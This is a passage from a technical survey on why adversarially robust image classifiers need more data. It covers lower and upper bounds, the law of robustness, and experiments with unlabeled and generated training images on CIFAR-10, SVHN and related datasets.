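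In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) wanted to explain why robust accuracy drops so much on new images. In one experiment they cite, an adversarially trained ResNet had 96% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on the test images.

For linear classifiers one can calculate the effect of an ℓ∞ attack on the complexity. The attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so in the formula above it contributes −ε‖w‖₁·Σσᵢ. The sum of n random signs has a typical size of √n. If the learner limits the ℓp norm of w to W, the largest possible ‖w‖₁ is W·d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attack therefore contributes a term of order

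ε·W·d^(1/q)/√n.

Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity under attack is at most the ordinary complexity plus this term. It is also at least the ordinary complexity, and at least a constant times this term. The term contains a factor of √d with an ℓ2 limit on the weights, but does not depend on the dimension with an ℓ1 limit.

A similar lower bound holds for neural networks. If the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices (the most that each matrix can stretch a vector) is allowed to reach r, the complexity under attack is at least of order rε√(d/n). Without an adversary, known upper bounds depend only logarithmically on d, though they also assume a limit on a second norm of the matrices.

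This √d comes from an upper bound on the test error, while the √d of Schmidt and colleagues comes from a proof that every learner fails with too few examples. An upper bound with a factor of √(d/n) guarantees a small error only once n is of order d, but a learner may succeed with fewer examples. The exponential bound for VC classes was also an upper bound, and a better proof removed it.

A lower bound on the Rademacher complexity doesn't imply a lower bound on the number of samples needed either. For a linear classifier, the attack subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, from every training and test margin, so the difference between the average training margin and the average test margin is the same with and without an attack. The complexity still rises by a term of order √(d/n), because it multiplies the margins by random signs, which usually don't sum to zero. Yin and colleagues write that the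 complexity matches the largest training–test difference in the class up to constants. In general this is true only after subtracting each function's mean, which removes the attack term for these margins.

With a nonlinear loss, the attack's effect no longer cancels exactly, so the attack can widen the difference. Even then, the classifier with the largest difference in the class may be one that no reasonable algorithm would choose.

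The theory suggests limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Yin and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST images, and an ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap between robust training error and robust test error. The gap also grew with the input dimension.

Upper bounds for networks are harder to obtain because finding the worst perturbation of an input is a hard optimization problem. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues replace the true adversarial loss with a larger one that is easier to compute. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such a substitute doesn't bound the gap between robust training and test error. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) describes the existing bounds as too loose to be informative in many settings, and derives new ones for linear classifiers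 and networks with one hidden layer.

### Fully connected and convolutional networks

Some lower bounds on data apply to one architecture together with one way of training it. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves such a bound for learning without an adversary. In a fully connected network, every first-layer neuron has a separate weight for each input coordinate, while a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one, so the difference in how much data they need has to come from training.

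The proof uses a symmetry of gradient descent. The output of a first-layer neuron with weights w depends on the input x only through w·x. Rotating all training inputs by R and replacing the initial weights w with Rw therefore leaves every inner product unchanged. The gradient with respect to w is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it rotates with them, and after each step the weights are still R times those of the network trained on the original data. The network trained on rotated data therefore gives a rotated test input the same label as the original network gives the unrotated input.

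If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, rotating them does not change their distribution. The network is then equally accurate, on average, on a task and on any rotation of it. To learn one task, it therefore needs enough examples to be able to learn every rotation of that task. This holds for any depth and width, and also with momentum or an ℓ2 penalty on the weights.

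In a simple example, each input has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that coordinate. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of new inputs are perpendicular to every training input. The prediction can depend only on inner products with the training inputs, because of the rotation symmetry, and for these new inputs the inner products are all zero. The network can't distinguish such an input from its negative, so its overall error is at least 1/4. A rule that uses the same weight for every coordinate needs only one example.

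The main theorem uses standard Gaussian inputs with 2d coordinates. The label is +1 if the sum of the squares of the first d coordinates is larger than that of the last d. Rotating this task produces a family of labeling rules with at least d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. As in the packing argument for halfspaces, Li, Zhang and Arora select a large set of rules that disagree on a constant fraction of inputs. The logarithm of the number of rules is of order d², and each label provides at most one bit, so the network needs order d² examples to get its error below a certain constant. A two-layer convolutional network that sums the squares within each half has only a few weights to learn, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on d.

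They also ran an experiment with inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, where the label depended on which of two colour channels had the larger norm. Convolutional networks did consistently better than fully connected ones on Gaussian noise and on real CIFAR-10 images.

The rotation argument does not cover Adam and AdaGrad, two popular training methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight. Reordering the coordinates does not affect their results, but rotating the data can. Li, Zhang and Arora prove a weaker bound for these methods using images with two white pixels on a black background, where the label depends on whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples to reach an expected error of 1/4, while a convolutional network needs about nine for a 99% chance of making no errors.

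The same argument strengthens the bounds for spherical Gaussian mixtures when training is rotation-symmetric. The lower bound of order d/s⁴ examples, where s is the length of μ in units of the noise, applies when the direction of μ is unknown. A fully connected network trained with this symmetry has the same expected standard error for every direction of μ, so it needs order d/s⁴ examples for each particular μ. This is true even when μ has a single nonzero coordinate, although a learner that exploited sparsity would then need far fewer.

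An ℓ2 budget also limits perturbations equally in all directions, so the √d requirement under that budget applies equally to every μ. The argument fails for an ℓ∞ adversary because a rotation changes which perturbations are allowed. It also fails for convolutional networks, which can benefit from similarities between neighboring pixels.

### The number of parameters a smooth fit requires

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove a lower bound on the size of a network rather than on the amount of data. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant of the function f that the network computes, which is the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ for all pairs of inputs. If a classifier predicts the sign of f, a perturbation of length ε can change the prediction at x only if |f(x)| ≤ Lε, so a small L protects every input where f is not close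 to zero.

Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical input has length 1. Suppose also that part of each label is random noise, and that the model's mean squared training error is below the variance of this noise by a fixed amount, so that it has fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every such model satisfies

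L ≥ c·√(nd/p),

where c depends on the noise and on logarithmic factors. Fitting n examples usually takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a constant L takes about nd.

The proof starts with a single function f with Lipschitz constant L and labels that are random signs. It assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function is rarely far from its mean. Specifically, f differs from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for a constant c. To fit the labels, f must equal +1 on some inputs and −1 on others. These values are 2 apart, so at least one of them is at least 1 away from the mean of f. Ignoring constants, f takes that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²).

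About half of the n examples have that label, so f fits all of them with probability about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of moderate size can represent about exp(p) essentially different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits the data is at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

For constant L, this bound is nearly the best possible. Random high-dimensional inputs are far apart, so a model can place a smooth bump of height yᵢ at each training input xᵢ. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

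Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry. A mixture of such distributions may not, because a smooth function can take very different values on well-separated components. Bubeck and Sellke extend the theorem to mixtures. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that assuming isoperimetry improves on a general-purpose concentration bound only when L is below order √d. At L = √d, the law requires only about n parameters, as many as an ordinary fit needs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) studies the problem without assuming isoperimetry.

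The law also requires that the parameters not be too large, because Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks with enormous weights can violate it. They left open whether two-layer networks can too, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses that case.

For a network of fixed size, additional examples raise the law's lower bound on L because the network has more noise to fit, so the law does not imply that robustness needs more data. The law also depends on label noise being fitted. In a Gaussian mixture with some flipped labels, a linear classifier with only d weights can be robust because it does not fit the flipped labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level might avoid the law in the same way.

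A large L also does not guarantee a high robust error. The Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope, which may occur where almost no inputs fall. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the data while the average of its squared gradient is exponentially small.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with an earlier experiment on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, and call the comparison highly speculative. Robust test accuracy in that experiment jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Each image has 784 pixels, but they assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, since images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. The product nd is then between about 1 and 10 million, which is closer to the observed parameter counts than n alone.

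For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension around a hundred times smaller than the number of pixels. They conclude that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had at most about a billion. But one of the studies they cite puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40, which would make nd about 560 million, a size networks had already reached. They doubt that such estimates measure the right dimension for their theorem. Until someone can measure it, the prediction for ImageNet is too uncertain to test.

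### Robustness on new inputs can require exponential size

The law of robustness concerns networks that fit their training data smoothly. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study how large a network must be to also classify new inputs robustly. They consider ReLU networks, whose neurons output max(0, t) for an input t, on data with well-separated classes. A moderately overparameterized network can reach high robust accuracy on the training set, but its robust error can be higher on new inputs than on the training set by a constant amount unless its size is exponential in d.

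A counting argument shows how robustness can require a network of size exponential in the dimension d. A d-dimensional space can hold exponentially many small regions at a fixed distance from one another. A classifier that is robust on the training set only has to label the regions around n examples correctly. To be robust on new inputs, it may have to label every region correctly, and the labels may follow no pattern. A network's number of parameters limits how many labelings it can produce, so a network of less than exponential size has to get many regions wrong.

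This limit applies even to a network trained on unlimited data. But it is a worst case over all well-separated data, and it can disappear when the labels follow a simple pattern. In the Gaussian mixture, for example, the best robust classifier has only d weights. Li, Jin and colleagues also show that a network of size exponential in k is enough if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, where k can be much smaller than d. The network size needed for photographs therefore depends on their effective dimension, which is as uncertain as it is for the law of robustness.

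### Robust networks that gradient descent does not find

Training may not produce a robust network even when the network is large enough to be robust. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient methods on clean data that form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The trained networks classify new inputs well, but small ℓ2 perturbations fool them. Robust networks exist for the same data.

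Gradient descent tends towards networks that fit the data with small weights. In the limit, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. A single neuron can therefore combine many clusters, which keeps the weights small overall but makes the network sensitive to many directions at once.

A linear classifier can be much less robust than a ReLU network on the same data. Suppose k = 100 clusters in d = 10,000 dimensions have perpendicular centres of length 100, and w is the sum of all centres, each multiplied by its label. The linear classifier w has a margin of 100² = 10,000 at every centre and a length of 100·√100 = 1,000, so a perturbation of length 10 reaches the boundary. A ReLU network can have a separate neuron for each cluster that responds only when the input is more than halfway from the origin to that cluster's centre. This network classifies every centre correctly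 under any perturbation shorter than 50, but it needs much larger weights in total, which is why gradient descent does not favour it.

In general, the shared rule withstands perturbations of length √(d/k), compared with √d/2 for the separate neurons. More examples from the same clusters do not remove this difference, because it depends on the centres and not on errors in estimating them. The result therefore limits standard training but does not cover adversarial training.

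*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for networks that minimize ordinary training error. Such networks use simple, easy-to-fit features and ignore more complex robust ones. If the training data become harder to fit when perturbed, the trained network may therefore have low robust accuracy.

### Transformers that learn a Gaussian mixture from their input

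A transformer, the type of network used in language models, can learn a new task from labeled examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and the examples are called demonstrations. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano studies how many demonstrations a transformer needs to classify robustly.

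Each task is a Gaussian mixture with the same mean μ and covariance Σ, except that a random rotation changes the orientation of both in each task. The transformer receives N clean demonstrations and one new input, which an adversary has shifted by up to ε√d in Euclidean length. Pretraining uses T such tasks and adjusts the transformer's weights to reduce the loss under the worst shift. The transformer is "linear" because its attention layers omit the softmax, which makes its output a linear function of the new input.

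For a known task, the best robust weight vector is (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ in that task's coordinates, where τ grows with the attack budget. The transformer approximates this vector layer by layer. The first layer can estimate μ by averaging yx over the demonstrations. Each later layer can multiply by the estimated covariance once more, so L layers can combine μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. This is enough when L is at least r, the number of distinct noise variances among the directions that carry signal.

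Kumano proves that, after adversarial pretraining, the excess robust error on a new task is at most of order 1/√T + 1/N. With standard pretraining, this error stays above a positive constant if r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations. With r = 1, as for spherical noise, both kinds of pretraining reach the optimum, which agrees with the earlier result that an ℓ2 attack doesn't change the best direction for spherical noise. The constants in these rates may depend on d, so we can't use the rates to determine how many demonstrations a high-dimensional task requires.

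A separate theorem answers that question when μ has length of order √d, the noise has constant size in every direction, and the attack budget is only a constant less than the length of μ. For a fixed excess error and large d, standard classification needs one sample, while robust classification needs on the order of √d.

The reason is again the angle φ between the estimated and the true mean, which lowers the average margin by ‖μ‖(1 − cos φ). This loss is about √d/(2N) when ‖μ‖ = √d and the noise has variance 1. It hardly matters without an attack, because the margin is of order √d, but an attack leaves only a constant margin, so N has to be of order √d. The table shows the averaging classifier, which a linear transformer can implement, for d = 10,000, ‖μ‖ = 100, unit noise and an ℓ2 budget of 97.

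| Demonstrations | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0% | practically 100% |
| 10 | practically 0% | 95% |
| 25 | practically 0% | 14% |
| 50 | practically 0% | 2.2% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | practically 0% | 0.13% |

In the mixture of Schmidt and colleagues, constant noise eliminates the gap between standard and robust sample complexity only when the perturbation budget is small. Here the budget is almost as large as the signal, so the gap exists even with constant noise.

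Kumano proves the lower bound only for linear transformers. The proof constructs exponentially many rotated tasks and shows that the right one cannot be identified from too few demonstrations. It then uses the fact that a linear transformer classifies with a single weight vector, which must point close to the true mean.

For spherical noise, the argument of Schmidt and colleagues extends the bound to every classifier. Their threshold for an ℓ2 budget of ε√d, about ε²σ²/(1 − ε²), is 16 demonstrations in the example, where ε is 0.97 and σ is 1. For a budget of √d − c it is about √d/(2c). A nonlinear transformer would therefore also need order √d demonstrations, at least on average over a Gaussian mean. (Kumano discloses that generative AI tools supplied critical ingredients for the proofs, and reports checking all of them independently.)

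Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes that were absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. Guessing gives 50% when the two classes are equally common, so the adversarially pretrained model's robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was barely better than chance.

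## Training-set size, unlabelled data and generated data in image classification

The Gaussian bounds suggest that a classifier may need many more images to resist attacks than to label clean images correctly. In experiments, extra images improve robustness, though more gradually than in the Gaussian mixture, and most of the benefit remains without their labels. Part of the benefit does not require new photographs, so a shortage of images cannot fully explain low robust accuracy.

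### Fewer training images, lower robust accuracy

Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network, a type of convolutional network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The network classified the training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. On MNIST, the same training method gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with only a small difference between training and test images.

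The CIFAR-10 network was therefore large enough, and its training effective enough, to be robust on its training images. The robustness did not carry over to new images, as one would expect if there were too few training images. But this could also happen if this kind of network made poor use of the images it was trained on.

Schmidt and colleagues measured the effect of training-set size by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They drew the subsets at random with equal class proportions, and each larger subset contained the smaller ones. They trained against several ℓ∞ budgets and tested each network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. For every subset size and test budget, they reported the best result over all training budgets and network sizes.

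On all three data sets, the networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than on clean images. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped rising long before accuracy under attack did. On MNIST, the thresholding layer discussed earlier reduced the number of images needed for accuracy under attack.

These curves show how many images are enough for particular networks, while the Gaussian theorem shows how many every learner needs. The experiment varied the number of images but not their dimension, so it does not test the factor √d.

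Whether robust learning needs more examples than standard learning also depends on the goal. In the earlier mixture with a mean of length 4, it needed more to reach an error of 1%, but slightly fewer to get within 1% of the best possible error. Nobody knows the best possible robust error for photographs, so the second comparison isn't possible for them.

A flat accuracy curve near 100% can also hide continued improvement. Carmon and colleagues adversarially trained networks on SVHN with a budget of 4/255, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. When they increased the labeled training set from 73,000 to 604,000 images, clean accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.5% and robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.4%. The gain in robust accuracy is four times as large in percentage points. Measured as a reduction in error, however, it is slightly smaller, because the clean error fell by 53% and the robust error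 by 45%. (The added images are easier than the original ones, so the number of images was not the only thing that changed.)

### Why the Gaussian bound counts inputs and not labels

In the Gaussian mixture, robustness requires many inputs but only a few labels. Carmon and colleagues prove this for self-training. The learner first averages yx over a few labeled examples to get a classifier. It uses this classifier to guess labels, called pseudo-labels, for m unlabeled inputs, and then averages those inputs multiplied by their pseudo-labels.

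Suppose a fraction e of the pseudo-labels is wrong. An input with a correct pseudo-label contributes μ to the average and one with a wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ, so the average is

(1 − 2e)μ + noise of standard deviation σ/√m in each coordinate.

Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so the learner can divide it by 1 − 2e. The result is as accurate as an average over (1 − 2e)²m correctly labeled examples. If the first classifier is wrong a third of the time, nine pseudo-labeled inputs are as useful as about one correctly labeled example. Wrong labels therefore raise the number of inputs needed by a constant factor, but with enough inputs the estimate can still get arbitrarily close to μ.

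This argument holds even though the pseudo-labels depend on the same noise that the learner must average out. A pseudo-label depends on the input only through its component along the first classifier's weight vector, so the noise in the other d − 1 directions is independent of the pseudo-label and averages out as before.

In Carmon and colleagues' version of the model, n₀ labeled examples are enough for a useful standard error. They prove that adding 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabeled inputs lowers the robust error to 0.1%. The constant 288 is 72 times larger than with labeled examples only, mainly because the proof allows 1 − 2e to be as small as 1/6, which accounts for a factor of 36.

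The actual requirement can be much lower. In the earlier example with d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 1/4, a classifier trained on one example mislabels only 0.004% of new inputs. It will almost certainly label four new inputs correctly, and averaging those gives the same robust error, 0.03%, as averaging four labelled examples.

For a harder case, let σ = 10, so that the first classifier mislabels 16% of inputs. Typical robust errors are then:

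| Labeled examples | Unlabeled inputs | Method | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Averaging | 84% |
| 25 | 0 | Averaging | 0.7% |
| 50 | 0 | Averaging | 0.009% |
| 1 | 25 | Self-training | 11% |
| 1 | 50 | Self-training | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | Self-training | 0.01% |
| 1 | 50 | Principal direction | 0.01% |

Self-training needs roughly twice as many inputs as averaging with true labels, since 1/(1 − 2e)² is 2.2 when e is 16%.

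This is consistent with the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues. Hiding some labels cannot make learning easier, so every learner still needs at least order ε²√d/log d inputs in total. At least one input must have a label, because replacing μ with −μ does not change the distribution of the unlabeled inputs.

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently proved a similar result. When σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, one labeled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabeled inputs give a robust error of at most 1%.

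The last row of the table uses the method from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019). The learner finds the direction in which the unlabeled inputs vary most, which is close to the line through the two class means. One labeled example then shows which end of the line belongs to the positive class. Zhai and colleagues prove that order d unlabeled inputs are enough for budgets up to 1/2.

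Order √d should also be enough for this method. The principal direction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each input's weight depends on how well it aligns with all the others. The inner product of two inputs averages d if they are from the same class and −d otherwise, with noise of order σ²√d, which is also of order d in this setting. With more than a few inputs, the combined signal from these inner products outweighs the noise, and the weights closely match the true labels, up to a common sign. The method is then almost the same as averaging with true labels. It does better than self-training in the table because it infers the labels from all 50 inputs together, while self-training labels each input using a single noisy example.

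Unlabeled inputs are less useful if some are irrelevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues model irrelevant inputs as pure noise centered at the origin. If only a fraction a of the inputs is relevant, the signal in the average is multiplied by a while the noise stays the same. The learner then needs 1/a² times as many inputs in total, which is four times as many when half are irrelevant, and 1/a times as many relevant ones.

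Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, restate the result for consistency regularization, a training method that encourages a network to make similar predictions on different versions of an image. For the Gaussian model, they use the same estimator as Uesato and colleagues, which again needs order √d unlabeled inputs. They describe the gap this estimator closes as a difference in error that grows like √d/log d, but an error cannot exceed one, so this must refer to the number of examples.

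### Unlabeled photographs

The idea behind self-training also applies to neural networks. Robust error is at most the standard error plus the probability that an allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Checking whether a prediction changes doesn't require the true label, so Zhai and colleagues propose using unlabeled data to reduce this probability. On CIFAR-10, it is much larger than the standard error. The network of Schmidt and colleagues mislabels about 13% of clean test images, and the attack adds another 40 percentage points to the error.

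Uesato and colleagues tested how much labels matter by hiding most of them. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 32.5%. Adding the remaining training images without labels raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images kept their labels. On SVHN, starting with 1,000 labelled images, the corresponding accuracies were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%. By these figures, adding the images without labels gave 94% of the improvement from adding them with labels on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN, slightly less than the "over 95%" in the paper's abstract.

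The SVHN experiment of Carmon and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the labels of the 531,000 extra images with pseudo-labels, robust accuracy was 86.0%, 0.4 points lower than with the true labels.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues also added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10 to pick the images that looked most like its ten classes, and removed any close to the test images. A second network, trained without attacks, supplied the pseudo-labels. They then trained the final network on all 550,000 images with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the prediction under attack.

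Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this raised robust accuracy to 62.5%, from 55.4% for TRADES without extra images, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. Without adversarial training, the same extra images gave a clean accuracy of 96.4% but a robust accuracy of zero, so they improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

These robust accuracies could be too high if the attacks missed some harmful perturbations. Carmon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This gives a statistical guarantee against every perturbation within a certain distance. At the smaller perturbation limit of 2/255, the extra images raised the guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

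The number of labels mattered little in these experiments too. With the 500,000 extra images, a network that used labels for 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 images had higher robust accuracy than a network trained on all 50,000 labeled images. The extra images still helped when half of them were irrelevant.

The improvement is still much more gradual than in the Gaussian mixture. Using eleven times as many images reduced the robust error on CIFAR-10 from 44.6% to 37.5%. In the Gaussian worked example, using four examples instead of one reduced it from 53% to 0.03%. The first 100,000 unlabeled images gave about half the benefit of all 500,000, though Carmon and colleagues warn that this trend is hard to assess because the training was difficult to tune. The theory correctly predicts that extra inputs help and that labels matter less, but the spherical mixture does not describe how fast robustness improves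 on photographs.

### Generated images

Generative models can provide new training images without further data collection. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generative models only on the original training images and added the generated images to the training set. At a budget of 8/255, their networks reached a robust accuracy of 66.10% on CIFAR-10 and 33.49% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. These results were 8.96 and 3.29 points higher than those of earlier networks trained without outside data, and better than those of most networks that had used such data.

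This appears to conflict with an information-theoretic lower bound. The generated images depend only on the training set and random numbers, so they contain no further information about the distribution of real images. Training a generator and then a classifier on its output still turns n examples into a classifier, so the Gaussian lower bound applies to it too.

Generated data can still help a learner that does not make the best use of its examples. In the earlier worked example with Gaussian coordinates for μ, one training example gives the averaging classifier a robust error of 53% and the best learner 14%. A generator could draw new inputs from N(yμ̂, τ²I), the distribution of a new input given that example. A learner that minimizes robust error on enough of these inputs finds the best robust classifier for the two Gaussians, and so reaches a robust error of 14% on real inputs.

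The generator turns a difficult statistical problem into one that adversarial training can solve with unlimited data. But it adds no information about μ, so generating more inputs cannot bring the error below 14%. If the learner averages the generated inputs, it recovers μ̂ with some added noise. Since μ̂ points in the same direction as the average of the original inputs, the learner does no better than if it had used that average directly.

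The generator in this example also relies on the data being Gaussian. An image generator has assumptions built into its design too, for example that nearby pixels tend to be related. Correct assumptions can reduce the number of images a learner needs, as knowing the blocks of equal coordinates reduced the number of samples needed in the Gaussian case.

Gowal and colleagues report that even unrealistic images drawn from a Gaussian improved robustness. A network seems unlikely to learn much about real objects from such images, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from how additional inputs affect training, for example by making it harder for the network to overfit a small set of images.

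Data augmentation creates variants of the training images by, for example, cropping them or changing their colors. Carmon and colleagues tried two popular forms of augmentation and found essentially no improvement in robustness. But *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a significant improvement when augmentation is combined with weight averaging, which uses the average of a network's weights over the course of training. The benefit of augmentation can therefore depend on how the network is trained.

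*Robust Alignment* also uses augmented images as its unlabeled inputs, noting that researchers usually compare adversarial training methods without allowing extra data. Its theorem does not cover these altered copies of the labeled images, because it requires new, independent inputs. In the Gaussian model, adding fresh noise to an old example gives no new information about μ.

Gowal and colleagues later achieved much higher robust accuracy than the 47% of 2018 with the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so 47% was not the limit for that training set. One cannot attribute the whole gain to generated data, because networks and training methods had also improved.

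### Scaling laws and the limits of robust accuracy

Better generators have further improved robust accuracy. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. They reached robust accuracies of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 at the same budget, again without outside data.

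In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to many adversarial training runs. These formulas predict robust accuracy from network size, the number of training images and the quality of the generated images. They found that earlier work had divided its computing power inefficiently between these factors. With a better division, their best network reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

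Their formulas also predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at around 90%. In a small study of attacked images, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. If this is right, part of the remaining robust error comes from how the task is defined, and more data cannot remove it. The gap between 74% and 90% accuracy could still shrink with more data, larger networks or better training. The formulas describe a trend in one family of methods, so the predicted limit need not hold for every classifier.

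### Other explanations for low robust accuracy

Another possible explanation, besides a lack of data, is that the classes are too close together. Bhagoji and colleagues tested this with their optimal-transport bound, which matches images from opposite classes that an adversary could make identical. They used classes 3 and 7 in each data set (cats and horses in CIFAR-10).

For ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this lower bound was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, at which point an adversary can turn any image uniform gray. For CIFAR-10, it stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2. The usual budget of 8/255, about 0.03, is less than a sixth of that, so overlap between these images cannot explain why networks fail at that budget.

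A finite sample can look well separated even when the full distribution overlaps or the learner has too few examples. The result is therefore compatible both with a shortage of data and with the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which some attacked images no longer matched their labels.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. In the Gaussian mixture, averaging with a fraction η of the labels flipped requires 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, or about 1.6 times as many when 10% are wrong. Wrong labels could harm a neural network more, because it can fit them individually, and by the law of robustness, fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more parameters. But the experiments with pseudo-labels suggest that moderate label noise does limited harm. Replacing pseudo-labels with true ones raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points on SVHN and, in the experiments by Uesato and colleagues,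 by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. These experiments changed the labels of the additional images, so they do not show what correcting mistakes in the original training sets would achieve.

The effect of network size is harder to separate from that of the amount of data. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues was large enough to fit its training images under attack, but a larger network might generalize better to new images. On SVHN, they needed a larger network to perform well against the stronger attacks. Their curves show the best result over the network sizes they tried, so network size could have limited performance at the largest training sets. Bartoldson and colleagues address this by varying network size and the amount of data together in their scaling laws.

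The training method also affects accuracy and robustness when the data and the network stay the same. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They identified the images closest to the decision boundary, which the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of that budget. Weakening the training perturbations on these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable choice of weaker perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening them on the other images reduced robustness considerably. Some of the loss in clean accuracy under adversarial training therefore comes from how strongly the method perturbs particular images, and a learner can recover it without more data.
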